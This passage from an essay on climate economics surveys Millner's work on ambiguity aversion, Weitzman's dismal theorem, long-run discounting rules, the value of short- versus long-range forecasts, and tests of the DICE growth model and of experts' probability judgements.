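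Heal and Millner's better argument is that axioms should be judged by their consequences. Each of Savage's axioms looks reasonable alone, but together they require a planner to state a precise probability for everything, even where there is almost no evidence. Heal and Millner draw a parallel with geometry. For almost 2,000 years mathematicians regarded Euclid's axioms as beyond question. In the eighteenth century Giovanni Saccheri assumed that one of them was false and derived a string of results. He found no contradiction in the most important case but rejected the assumption anyway. He had stumbled on a geometry that physicists now need. Euclid's geometry still works well over short distances, and Heal and Millner would similarly keep expected utility for private decisions, small projects and cases with good data.

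They accept that someone might reasonably prefer to keep Savage's axioms, even if that means inventing probabilities. The comparison with geometry shows only that other axioms can be consistent, which few of their opponents deny. If the worry is that guesses will be mistaken for science, an analyst can publish the result under each model and under several sets of weights, without assuming any aversion to ambiguity.

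A more technical objection is that some ambiguity-averse planners will choose a policy and then want to drop it when new evidence arrives, much like the committees that reverse themselves when their members discount at different rates. The version of the smooth model used in the DICE calculations avoids this because Klibanoff and his colleagues built consistency over time into its axioms.

### When catastrophe dominates everything

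Weitzman's 2009 argument, which he called the dismal theorem, stays within expected utility and shows that it breaks down when two assumptions are combined. The first is that an extra dollar becomes more valuable without limit as people approach having nothing. The second is that outcomes follow a "fat-tailed" distribution, in which probability falls only slowly as outcomes get worse.

With an η of 2, an extra dollar is worth 100 times as much to someone with a tenth of today's consumption, and 10,000 times as much to someone with a hundredth. If those outcomes have chances of 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000, they add 1 and 10 to the expected value of an extra dollar in the future. A 1 in 10,000 chance of having a thousandth of today's consumption adds another 100, and so on without end. The expected value of a guaranteed extra dollar is therefore infinite, whichever side is right about ρ. Weitzman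 thought fat tails were unavoidable because no one can learn from a few observations how widely the outcomes might range.

Millner (2013), in *On Welfare Frameworks and Catastrophic Climate Risks*, sorted the criticisms of this argument. Several economists had pointed out that an infinite value for the first dollar does not require society to give up everything. Once it has put some consumption safely aside for the future, nobody can fall to zero and the infinity disappears. Millner replied that climate policy offers no such guarantee, since cutting emissions only makes disaster less likely. He then worked out when the total, and not just the first dollar, stays finite:

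k > 1 + γ(η − 1)

A larger k means that the probability of extreme warming falls faster, and a larger γ means that damage rises more steeply with temperature. DICE has a γ of 2, and a standard simple model of climate sensitivity has a k of 2. With these values, the total is finite only if η is below 1.5. Weitzman's estimate of γ, about 6.7, lowers that limit to 1.15.

Other critics objected to the fat tails, arguing that the planet takes longer to warm fully when climate sensitivity is higher, so there may be a physical limit on warming by any given date. Millner accepted this but thought it was not enough. Standard damage functions keep consumption above zero even at temperatures high enough to boil human blood. If consumption can reach zero, even a tiny chance of that makes expected utility infinitely negative when η is at least 1.

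The criticism Millner found convincing concerns the standard utility function, which economists use largely because it is convenient and which expected utility theory does not require. He tried an alternative whose parameter ν (nu) keeps the value of an extra dollar finite even at zero consumption. For one fat-tailed distribution, raising ν from 0.001 to 1 cut the value of a guaranteed future dollar by a factor of about 100 million. Weitzman's conclusion therefore depends on how bad a society thinks a catastrophe would be, which is partly an ethical question.

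Millner also cites a theorem by Graciela Chichilnisky that sufficiently improbable events cannot change the choice of policy if there is a limit to how bad things can get. He concludes that this resolves Weitzman's problem for choosing policies. That seems too strong, because what counts as sufficiently improbable depends on the limit. A policy that lowers utility by one unit but removes a one-in-a-million chance of losing 10 million units is still worth adopting, because it prevents an expected loss of 10 units.

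A government also cannot simply ask people how much they would pay to avoid a disaster. Nordhaus had noted that societies spend little on defence against asteroids. Millner constructed an example in which everyone's utility has a lower limit but the population's combined utility does not, because a tiny minority is extremely averse to risk. Similarly, when a group adds up utilities, its most patient members come to dominate how it values the distant future. Millner's example works only if there is no upper limit on how risk-averse people can be, which he concedes is open to doubt.

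Catastrophes also kill people, and Weitzman's formula includes only the average wellbeing of those still alive. That average can rise when someone whose life is not worth living joins a population that is even worse off. If wellbeing is added up instead, a large enough number of barely tolerable lives can outweigh any number of good ones. Millner favours critical-level utilitarianism, which values a population of N people with average wellbeing U at N(U − α), where α is a positive threshold. Under this formula, extreme misery counts for less if few people are left to suffer it.

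This rule has its own awkward feature. If zero marks a life barely worth living and α is 2, then 100 people with a wellbeing of 1 score −100 and one person with a wellbeing of −1 scores −3, so the rule ranks the single miserable life higher. In *Intergenerational equity under catastrophic climate change*, Méjean and colleagues later took up Millner's complaint that climate economists had largely ignored how to value changes in population.

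### From known probabilities to ambiguity

*Long Run Cost Benefit Rules* (2024) works in the opposite direction from Millner's earlier work on ambiguity, starting with ordinary expected values and arriving at a rule that looks like ambiguity aversion.

The starting point is Weitzman (1998), *Why the Far-Distant Future Should Be Discounted at Its Lowest Possible Rate*, which considers a planner who does not know the future discount rate. Suppose it is either 1% or 5% for ever, with equal chances. Then $1,000 due in 100 years is worth either $368 or $7 today. The average is $187, which implies a discount rate of about 1.7%. For $1,000 due in 300 years, the values are $50 and a small fraction of a cent, which average to $25 and imply a rate of about 1.2%. The effective rate keeps falling towards 1% because the 5% case soon adds almost nothing to the average. Britain and France use declining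 rates, and Freeman, Groom and Pizer have examined whether the United States should follow.

Millner extends this to a large class of economies that change randomly over time. He ranks risky projects by their expected present value as the date of the benefits moves further and further away. How long a discount rate persists makes a great difference, as a simple calculation shows:

| Behaviour of the discount rate | Effective rate in the very long run |
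|---|---|
| 1% or 5% for ever | 1.00% |
| 1% or 5%, with a 1% chance of switching each year | 1.77% |
| 1% or 5%, drawn afresh each year | 2.98% |

The two rates are equally likely in every row, so the average is always 3%. Probability theory gives one formula that covers all three:

long-run rate = minimum over q of [average rate under q + c(q)]

Here q is the share of years spent at each rate, and c(q) is a penalty that measures how quickly the chance of such a history shrinks over time. If the rate is drawn afresh each year, a long run of mostly 1% years soon becomes very unlikely, so its penalty is high. The sum of the average rate and the penalty is lowest when 51% of years have the low rate, which gives an average of 2.96% plus a penalty of 0.02%. If the rate never changes, the chance that every year is a 1% year stays at one half, so that history has no penalty and the minimum is Weitzman's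 1%.

In 2006 Fabio Maccheroni, Marinacci and Aldo Rustichini proposed variational preferences, a model of ambiguity aversion that uses a formula of this kind. Their decision-maker considers every possible set of probabilities, adds a penalty for the implausible ones and judges each option by the lowest total. In the long-run problem the planner knows all the probabilities, and the formula takes the same form only because unlikely histories with low discount rates account for so much of the value. *Dynamic choices, temporal invariance and variational discounting* (2024) uses a similar penalty for a planner who considers every discount rate but wants some to count for more.

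Millner finds that, in general, no set of probabilities can express the long-run ranking of projects. Suppose the discount rate is permanently either 1% or 5%, and three projects have the same constant benefits if it is 1%. If it is 5%, the benefits of project A stay constant, those of B grow by 2% a year and those of C grow by 4.5%. Their present values therefore shrink by 5%, 3% and 0.5% a year in the 5% case, and all shrink by 1% a year in the 1% case. Only the slowest shrinkage matters in the long run, so A and B tie and C ranks first. Because A and B differ only in the 5% case, their tie implies that this case has no weight, but C's higher rank implies that it has some. No fixed probabilities can produce both results. They can express the ranking if the rate is drawn afresh each year, because the planner then only needs to average the yearly factors using the 50% chances.

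A rule like this is cautious only in a limited sense. Low discount rates usually go with low growth, so the rule gives great weight to futures in which people are poor. But it ranks C first because of the case most favourable to C. The effective rate can also take a long time to approach its limit. In Weitzman's example it is still 1.7% after a century, and the probabilities still matter a good deal.

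Millner first issued the paper in December 2024 as *Ambiguity and the language of long run risk*. In January 2025 he sent that draft to an online forum of decision theorists, telling them the subject was fairly new to him. Its abstract goes further than the present one. It presents every variational preference as a ranking of long-run risks and, under natural conditions, every such ranking as a variational preference. It also proposes an evolutionary explanation of ambiguity aversion. The size of a family line after many generations is a product of many growth factors, just as the present value of a distant payoff is a product of many discount factors. Natural selection might therefore favour creatures that choose as if they disliked ambiguity. That could explain why people prefer the urn with known contents, but it would not make their preference a good guide for governments. The abstract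 for *Long Run Cost Benefit Rules*, which Millner presented in Toulouse in May 2026, does not mention evolution.

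## How much it matters to predict the distant future

Planners often complain that forecasters cannot predict far enough ahead. In a 2016 report, the American National Academy of Sciences expected large benefits to society from weather forecasts that reach weeks and months into the future. Other writers say that towns need reliable local projections before they can prepare for climate change, or that pension systems need growth forecasts covering several decades. They all reason that because the distant future is very uncertain, forecasts of it would be very useful.

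Millner and Heyen (2021), in *Prediction*, argue that the conclusion doesn't follow. People can revise most long-run plans along the way, and short-run forecasts will eventually cover what is distant today. An earlier draft, *Valuing predictability* (Millner and Heyen, 2017), illustrates the mistake with a story from the economist Kenneth Arrow, who worked as a military weather forecaster in the Second World War. His unit found that its month-ahead forecasts did no better than chance and asked to stop making them. They were told that the commanding general knew the forecasts were no good, but "he needs them for planning purposes".

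Predictability is how precisely forecasters can predict an outcome a given time ahead, which is different from how uncertain the outcome is today. The head of a relief agency may have only a vague idea on Sunday where a hurricane will land on Friday, but she knows that the forecast will improve on Monday and again on Tuesday. The value of forecasters' skill to her depends on all of these updates and on what it costs her to change her plans.

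### A planner who follows a moving target

In the model, the best choice changes from year to year. Suppose that X is the capacity of a town's drains and θ is the capacity that would suit that year's rain. The planner chooses X each year to maximise the expected value of

−½ Σ βⁿ [(Xₙ₊₁ − θₙ)² + α(Xₙ₊₁ − Xₙ)²]

The first squared term is the loss from missing the year's target, and the second is the cost of moving. A larger α makes moving more expensive. A higher β, the yearly discount factor, means a more patient planner. Costs rise with the square of the move, so one move of 10 units costs ten times as much as ten moves of 1. Early warning therefore saves money by letting the planner make several small moves instead of one large one.

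The best rule is a weighted average of the present position and the expected targets, μ:

Xₙ₊₁ = aXₙ + b₀μ₀ + b₁μ₁ + b₂μ₂ + …, where bₜ = (a/α)(aβ)ᵗ

The online appendix to Millner and Heyen's *Prediction* derives *a*, the weight a planner puts on their present position, which rises from 0 towards 1 as the cost of moving increases. With a β of 0.95 and an α of 1, *a* is 0.39. The planner puts another 39% of the weight on this year's expected target, 14% on next year's and 5% on the one after. With an α of 8, the present position gets 72%. This second planner is very inflexible, and the variance of their choices is only 3% of the target's, compared with 20% for the first planner.

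Every year the planner also receives a new set of forecasts, one for each future year. A forecast made m years ahead has precision τₘ, where precision is one divided by the variance of the error. Precisions add, so if the planner's estimate for some year has a precision of 1 and a forecast with a precision of 9 arrives, the updated estimate has a precision of 10 and its variance falls from 1 to 0.1.

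### What a forecast is worth at each horizon

The value of predictability at horizon m is the planner's gain from slightly more precision in every forecast made m years ahead. If the planner has no other forecasts, its value relative to that of one-year predictability is

Rₘ = β^(m−1) × (1/φ)^(m−1) × [1 − (a²β)ᵐ]/(1 − a²β)

The first factor is discounting, which lowers the value of long-range forecasts because their benefits arrive later. The second is the planner's initial uncertainty, because a forecast is more useful when uncertainty is greater. If φ is 1, all years are equally uncertain, and if φ is 0.9, the variance grows by about 5% for each year ahead. The last factor is the benefit of early warning, which grows with the horizon, and grows faster when α is high.

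With a β of 0.95 and a φ of 1, ten-year predictability is worth 73% as much as one-year predictability to the flexible planner and 123% as much to the inflexible one. With a φ of 0.9, the figures are 190% and 318%. The relative value of predictability keeps rising at longer horizons whenever φ is no greater than β, whatever the cost of moving, so the complaint about forecasters looks justified so far.

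The model has no parameter for persistence. The target may drift in a direction that the planner expects, but a surprise in one year does not help predict the next. Millner and Heyen (2018), in a draft of *Prediction*, explain that with persistence, a forecast for year ten would also help predict year nine, so nobody could assign its value to a single horizon. Real environmental conditions, such as sea level, are often persistent. Good measurements of the present would then help predict the distant future, which favours short-run forecasting, but a lasting change would also give the planner more reason to prepare early. The model cannot show which effect is larger.

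### When the planner already has short-run forecasts

The formula for Rₘ leaves out the argument's main point, that forecasts can replace one another. The table shows how much this matters in an example using the same model, where β is 0.95, every year starts with a precision of 1, and every forecast the planner receives has a precision of 9. It gives the value of adding ten-year forecasts as a percentage of what one-year forecasts alone would be worth to the same planner.

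| Forecasts the planner already has | Flexible planner (α = 1) | Inflexible planner (α = 8) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73% | 123% |
| One year ahead | 14% | 64% |
| One, two, three, four and five years ahead | 0.3% | 4% |

For the inflexible planner, ten-year forecasts go from being worth more than one-year forecasts to being worth almost nothing. Even this planner gives little weight to targets ten or more years away, and shorter forecasts will have covered those targets by the time they matter.

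Millner and Heyen measured the same effect by giving the planner an imaginary fixed budget of precision to divide among horizons. With a β of 0.95, and with initial uncertainty growing fast enough for the formula to favour the long run, the planner still put most of the budget into forecasts one to four steps ahead. Very little went to horizons beyond ten steps, even with an α of 8. The paper's main result is that short-run predictability can matter much more than long-run predictability, even when moving is expensive, the planner is patient and the distant future is very uncertain.

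Under the budget, a unit of precision is equally easy to obtain at every horizon. Millner and Heyen do not mean this as a model of costs. They expect short-run precision to be cheaper in practice, because better measurements can often provide it, while long-run forecasts tend to need new science.

A planner who learns something ten years ahead still knows it one year ahead. In the worked case, a planner who already has ten-year forecasts therefore gains only 40% of the usual benefit from one-year forecasts, and nearly all of that comes in the first nine years, before the first date that a ten-year forecast covers. If forecasts were as precise at ten years as at one, a planner who did not discount the future would prefer the ten-year forecasts. The advantage of short-run forecasts in the model thus depends on discounting and on the early years without long-range forecasts. In practice, short-run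 forecasts are also nearly always more precise, which adds to their advantage.

Long-run predictability matters more when moving is expensive, the planner is patient, uncertainty grows quickly further into the future and forecasts for the years in between are poor. Some of these conditions are easy to meet. If β is 0.95, φ is 1 and the planner has no other forecasts, two-year predictability is worth more than one-year predictability once α exceeds about 0.4.

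The 2017 draft applied the model to forecasts of Atlantic hurricane paths between 1970 and 2015. Forecast errors fell at every horizon, and most at the longest ones. But for planners with an α of 1 or less, much of the gain in value came from the modest improvements at short range. Improvements beyond 48 hours became important only when α was above about 4, and those beyond 96 hours still made up less than 15% of the gain. Nobody had measured α for an actual relief agency, so the exercise shows how the importance of long-range accuracy varies with flexibility, but not what hurricane forecasts are worth.

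### Choices that cannot be reversed

Millner and Heyen exclude one-off decisions from their claim. A farmer who has planted a crop cannot swap it two months later, so a seasonal forecast has to be good when the farmer plants. The American Economic Association's summary for general readers, *Flexible decision-making and short-term forecasts* (2021), uses the same contrast. In it, Millner advises planners to "keep conscious of the fact that you can always adjust".

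As α rises without limit, the best policy for the model's planner is to stay at the inherited position for ever, so forecasts at every horizon become worthless. A very high α therefore does not represent an irreversible choice such as building a dam, because the builder still has to choose a position.

The model can represent the dam with a small change, in which the planner chooses X once, at no cost, and keeps it forever. The best choice is then a weighted average of all the expected targets, with weight (1 − β)βᵗ on year t. With a β of 0.95, years ten and beyond get 60% of the weight. Those years get only about 2% of the weight on expected targets when the planner is inflexible, with an α of 8, but can still adjust. Forecasts that arrive after the dam is built are useless, however precise they are. If the builder can wait, or build a dam that is easy to raise later, short-run forecasts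 regain some of their value.

This limits what the paper can contribute to the debate over whether the far future is too unpredictable to guide action. The Global Priorities Institute, where that question was central, published the paper in its own series as *Prediction* (Millner and Heyen, 2020). The paper answers the objection that a long-run policy should not be started because nobody can foresee the next century, as long as later decision-makers can correct the policy. It is much less helpful for actions meant to change the far future permanently. In the model, the planner's choices do not affect the target. Millner and Heyen therefore consider the model a fair description of a town adapting to climate change, but not of the world deciding how far to cut emissions.

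The model also treats a prediction error of a given size as equally harmful in every state of the world, which the paper calls a symmetric baseline. That baseline does not fit errors that cause extinction or other losses that later generations cannot repair. For such risks, early warning could be worth far more than the paper's results suggest.

### Testing a century of growth forecasts

Relying on short-run forecasts is more attractive if long-run forecasts are bad. Millner and McDermott (2016), in *Model confirmation in climate economics*, tested the growth model inside DICE, the climate-economy model that Millner also used in his work on ambiguity and discounting. Climate scientists routinely check whether their models can reproduce the past, but economists had rarely done this for the economic part of models like DICE.

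Growth in DICE comes mainly from total factor productivity, the part of output that the amounts of capital and labour do not explain. In the model, productivity growth starts at one rate and slowly declines to a lower one. Using American data from 1870 to 2010, Millner and McDermott estimated this pattern for one period and compared the resulting forecast with what happened next. They made the test easier by giving the model the true future size of the labour force.

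In the first test they used the data for 1870–1920 to forecast the rest of the twentieth century. The model fitted those first 50 years well, and an economist in 1920 would have had no reason to find its forecast odd, but it badly underestimated productivity after the Second World War. The error compounded because lower predicted productivity reduced predicted investment, which reduced predicted output further.

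They then repeated the exercise for each year from 1900 to 1980, using the previous 30 years of data to forecast the next 30. Under common settings, about half of the social cost of carbon in DICE depends on outcomes in that period, although 30 years is short for climate policy. In most years, actual growth fell outside the forecast range. The 50-year forecasts made from 1920 to 1960 did poorly before the Second World War and well after it, so testing the model only on recent data would have made it look reliable.

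The failure rate should be interpreted cautiously, because the ranges allowed for uncertainty about the model's parameters but not for unexpected shocks, so they were bound to be too narrow. Forecasts made in neighbouring years also share nearly all of their outcomes, so there are only a few independent tests, all from one country. Still, analysts who use the model in the same way today risk the same failures. Two newer models designed to explain technical change did no better. They were either impossible to estimate as specified or so unstable that their predictions ran out of control.

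Millner and McDermott compare growth theory to the theory of natural selection, which explains why species differ without predicting how they will evolve. They recommend testing the parts of these models that can be tested, using several models with different structures, and choosing policies with methods that do not treat the models' outputs as known probabilities. Revising policy often also helps, because a government can change its carbon price when growth differs from what it expected, although it cannot as easily remove the carbon dioxide emitted under the old price.

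### Do experts' probabilities capture what they know?

Governments can also ask experts, who know where the models are weak. Surveys usually record experts' views as probabilities, which assumes that their beliefs take that form. Millner, Calel and colleagues (2012) tested this assumption on 29 climate scientists in *Do probabilistic expert elicitations capture scientists' uncertainty about climate change?*

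Each scientist first gave a median estimate of climate sensitivity, a low value they thought it had a 5% chance of falling below, and a high value they thought it had a 5% chance of exceeding. They then chose between bets. Someone whose median was 3°C, for example, could choose a bet that paid $50 if the true value was above 3°C, or one that paid $50 if a red ball was drawn from an urn with 50 red and 50 blue balls. A scientist who was indifferent between betting above and below 3°C, and between red and blue, should also have been indifferent between the climate bet and the urn. Anyone who strictly preferred one of them was not acting on a single set of probabilities. The scientists also faced similar bets at their low and high values, and the classic choice between an urn with known contents and one with unknown contents.

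Five of the 29 (17%) made choices about climate sensitivity that no set of probabilities could explain. Nine (31%) did so with the two urns, a low rate compared with up to 80% in other studies. If ambiguity caused the odd climate bets, the same people should tend to appear in both groups:

| | Inconsistent climate bets | Consistent climate bets |
|---|---|---|
| Inconsistent urn bets | 3 | 6 |
| Consistent urn bets | 2 | 18 |

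A third of the scientists in the first row made inconsistent climate bets, compared with a tenth of those in the second. If the two behaviours were unrelated, a gap at least this large would arise about 8% of the time (P = 0.083). For bets on the high value alone, the probability was 4.5%. That fits the physics, because past temperatures provide the least evidence about very high sensitivity. Scientists who gave wide ranges were no more likely to bet inconsistently than those who gave narrow ones, so the width of a scientist's range is a poor guide to how much they trust it.

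The evidence is suggestive but limited. If one of the three scientists in the top left cell had made consistent climate bets, the gap between the two rows would have shrunk by almost half. Most of the sample also behaved as if they did have probabilities. But Millner and colleagues deliberately chose one of the most studied quantities in climate science, and they expect ambiguity to be more common for regional climate or ocean currents. Ambiguity is also a problem for the prediction model, which assumes that its planner knows exactly how precise every forecast is. A town that relies on experts may not know how precise even next year's forecast is, and is less likely to know this for a forecast 50 years ahead.
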